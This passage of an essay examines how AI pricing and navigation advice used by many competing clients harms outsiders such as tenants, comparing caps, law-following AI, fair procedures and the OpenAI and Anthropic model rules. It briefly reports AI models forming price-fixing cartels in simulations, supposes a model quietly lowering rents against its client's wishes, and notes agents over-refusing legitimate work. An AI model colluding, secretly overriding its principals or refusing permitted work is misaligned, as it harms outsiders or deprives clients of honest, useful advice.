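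AI companies have reasons to avoid choosing the weight themselves. OpenAI says in *our approach to the model spec* that benefiting humanity is its own goal and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It argues that training models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Korinek and Balwit similarly warn that an altruist who misjudges society's preferences becomes a dictator.

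A provider that advised most of a city's landlords would set rents across the city through its choice of ω, as a rent regulator does, but without elections, hearings or appeals. Even if it lowered rents to help tenants, it might break the law. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that an agreement among competing doctors on maximum fees was illegal per se.

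The provider can't avoid a choice, since giving tenants a weight of zero is also a decision about how much they pay. But own-client advice leaves much less to the provider's discretion. The provider has to estimate what each landlord would earn at different rents, but it doesn't have to decide how much weight to give a tenant's dollar.

### Knowing what outsiders lose

The cost to tenants of a small rent increase is fairly easy to estimate. It is about one unit of money per home for each unit of rent, and pricing software already records how many homes its clients let. The effect of a larger increase is harder to measure because some of the people it harms are no longer tenants. A survey of the street's tenants at a rent of 50 would miss the 33 people who would have rented there at 33.3.

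Other effects don't appear in the clients' records. A navigation service records how long its clients' journeys take, but not how much noise or danger those journeys bring to a residential street. Its operator would have to ask residents, who would have a reason to exaggerate.

### Limits in place of weights

A provider could limit outsiders' losses instead of weighing them against clients' gains. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show how to combine the two approaches. They suppose that each person values an outcome by adding up its features, such as its cost or the time it takes, with personal weights. They define a model's impact as a list of how much its choices change each feature on average. Finding the model that does the most good overall then becomes a standard optimization problem. Limiting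 the harm to any person or group rules out some possible impacts, and the optimization finds the best one that remains.

Limits matter most when a few people bear the cost. Suppose a shortcut through a residential street saves a navigation service's clients 500 in total and costs ten residents 40 each. A service that gave everyone equal weight would send the traffic there, because the clients' savings exceed the residents' total cost of 400. If the costs rise in proportion to traffic, a limit of 20 per resident would allow only half the traffic.

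On the two-landlord street, capping the rent at 33.3 has the same effect as setting the weight ω to 0.5. But a fixed cap does not adjust when costs change. If the cost per tenant rose from zero to 40, the rent under the weight would rise to 60, which is also the new competitive rent. With the rent still capped at 33.3, landlords would lose 6.7 on every home they let.

A better limit would change with the market and would not require anyone to choose a value of ω. The provider could promise that its advice will never leave any group of outsiders worse off than own-client advice would. This rule would forbid a pooled rent of 50, because own-client advice would be a rent of 33.3. It would allow a pooled toll of 25 on the toll road, because own-client advice there would be a toll of 33.3.

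Such a rule works only if its benchmark is set correctly. If the provider measured harm against the rents landlords already charge, and pooling had already raised those rents to 50, the increase would count as harmless. A provider that underestimated how many tenants a rent increase drives away would also set the benchmark too high, so an auditor would need to check that estimate. The limit would also have to apply to the combined loss from all clients, since the loss from any single recommendation might be small enough to pass.

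### Obeying the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when the people they work for want them to. This is another limit on what the AI may do, used instead of giving weight to outsiders, but legislatures and courts set it rather than the provider. It would have stopped the AI models that formed price-fixing cartels in business simulations, if real law had applied to the simulated businesses.

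Obedience to law would do less about a provider that pools its clients without an agreement, because competition law generally has no rule against that. Korinek and Balwit distinguish social misalignment that arises because an operator breaks existing norms from misalignment that arises because the norms don't yet cover a new kind of harm. Obedience to law deals with the first problem, but accidental pooling through citywide trials is mostly an example of the second.

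Defenders of law-following AI can reply that it would make new laws more effective. If a legislature required AI services to optimize their advice to each client for that client alone, agents designed to obey the law would comply without tenants having to sue. But where the law is unsettled, an agent would have to guess what it requires. Federal judges have disagreed about which standard applies to shared rent software, and an agent that avoided everything a court might forbid could refuse useful work, such as forecasting demand.

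### Fair treatment of competing claims

In *A matter of principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that AI should follow principles that come out of a fair process, rather than simply carry out its user's intentions. Their reason is that developers owe a justification to everyone their systems affect, including people with different values. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* takes a similar view and includes laws, norms and ethical standards among these principles.

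Tenants might accept that a landlord charges what the market allows, as long as other landlords compete for them. It is hard to see why they should accept paying 16.7 more so that the landlord's software can protect a neighbouring landlord's profit. Landlords could reasonably reject a rent that doesn't cover their costs. Together, these objections rule out pooled rents and rents below cost, but leave everything in between.

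A critic could object that this approach only replaces a disagreement about the right rent with one about the right procedure. The software still needs a number, and a fair process might take years to produce one. But the choice of number matters less once the worst options are ruled out. If a rent board or legislature later chose a rent between cost and the competitive rent, the provider could adopt it. Until then, own-client advice would stay within that range.

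### A vote for outsiders

A fair process could include asking outsiders directly. They now have little say in how developers train language models. Developers usually pool people's ratings of different answers, and Wojtowicz and colleagues cite research finding that this can give minorities too little weight. A tenant whose landlord asks an assistant for advice doesn't see the answer, so the tenant can't rate it.

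Giving tenants a say would create the opposite danger if the service relied on people's own reports of how strongly they felt. A tenant could claim that a small rent increase would be ruinous, and a landlord could claim the same about a small cut. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that some methods remove any reason to lie. One puts each choice to a vote in which people say only which option they prefer. Another picks one participant at random and follows that person's wishes.

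These methods resist exaggeration but don't account for real differences in what people have at stake. If the two landlords and the 133 tenants voted on the street's rent, the tenants would choose zero every time. If the service picked one person at random to set it, it would pick a tenant more than 98% of the time, and under either method no one would keep letting homes.

It would be more sensible to let people vote on general rules, with a limit on the losses the result can impose on any group. People vote differently on a rule for a whole country than on their own rent, partly because many also own homes, run businesses or hold shares in property companies. But if only the city's residents voted, the people who would have moved there at a lower rent still wouldn't have a vote.

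### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company wants its GPT models to behave, listed preventing serious harm to "users or others" as a goal. OpenAI published a new edition on October 29, 2026, built on five values. The foundation is being faithful to what people intend, and two of the other values, harm minimization and care, bear directly on outsiders. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimization includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

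The rule in OpenAI's Model Spec closest to the problem of outsiders concerns side effects. A model needs explicit and specific permission before causing side effects that harm other people beyond what social norms allow, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese report comparing the new edition with the previous one. The user can now override this principle, which no instruction in a conversation could do under the previous edition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change, though he cites an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference.

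A rule that the user can waive protects outsiders poorly when the user profits from the harm. A landlord who wants a higher rent would readily waive it, and might not even need to, since charging as much as tenants will pay is a normal business practice. The harm from pooling comes from giving the same kind of advice to the landlord next door, and published accounts of the new edition don't mention a rule for effects that add up across customers.

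OpenAI also limits how far a model should act on its own view of the public interest. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the company says a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency. A GPT model that quietly lowered its recommended rents to help tenants would seem to do that. It could instead tell the landlord how higher rents would affect tenants and let the landlord decide.

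OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should be able to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Advising two competitors is arguably such a situation, but a model that sees only one of the conversations has little to base its judgment on. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the document.

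Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement, as Mowshowitz notes. It distinguishes the parties whose instructions Claude follows (Anthropic, businesses that build on Claude, and users) from everyone else. Claude should still care about other people. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. This approach is closer to own-client advice within ethical limits than to a social objective.

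The constitution addresses some effects of scale. It notes that copies of the same model make highly correlated choices, so their mistakes compound. It also suggests that Claude imagine all the people who might send the same message and choose the best policy for answering them. This exercise is mainly for requests that most people make innocently but whose answers a few could misuse.

Imagining everyone who might ask Claude the same question protects outsiders only if Claude also considers the people who aren't asking. If a thousand competing landlords ask what rent to charge, imagining them all could lead Claude to recommend the rent they would set together, because that earns them the most. A policy that also counted their tenants' interests would recommend a lower rent.

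The developer can notice combined effects more easily than the model can. A model usually sees one client's conversation, while the developer can find out how many competing businesses use its service to set prices and whether their prices rise as more of them join. The developer also decides what to reward in training. If it rewarded pricing advice based on citywide profits, the model could learn to recommend 50 even if the developer's published rules required it to care about tenants.
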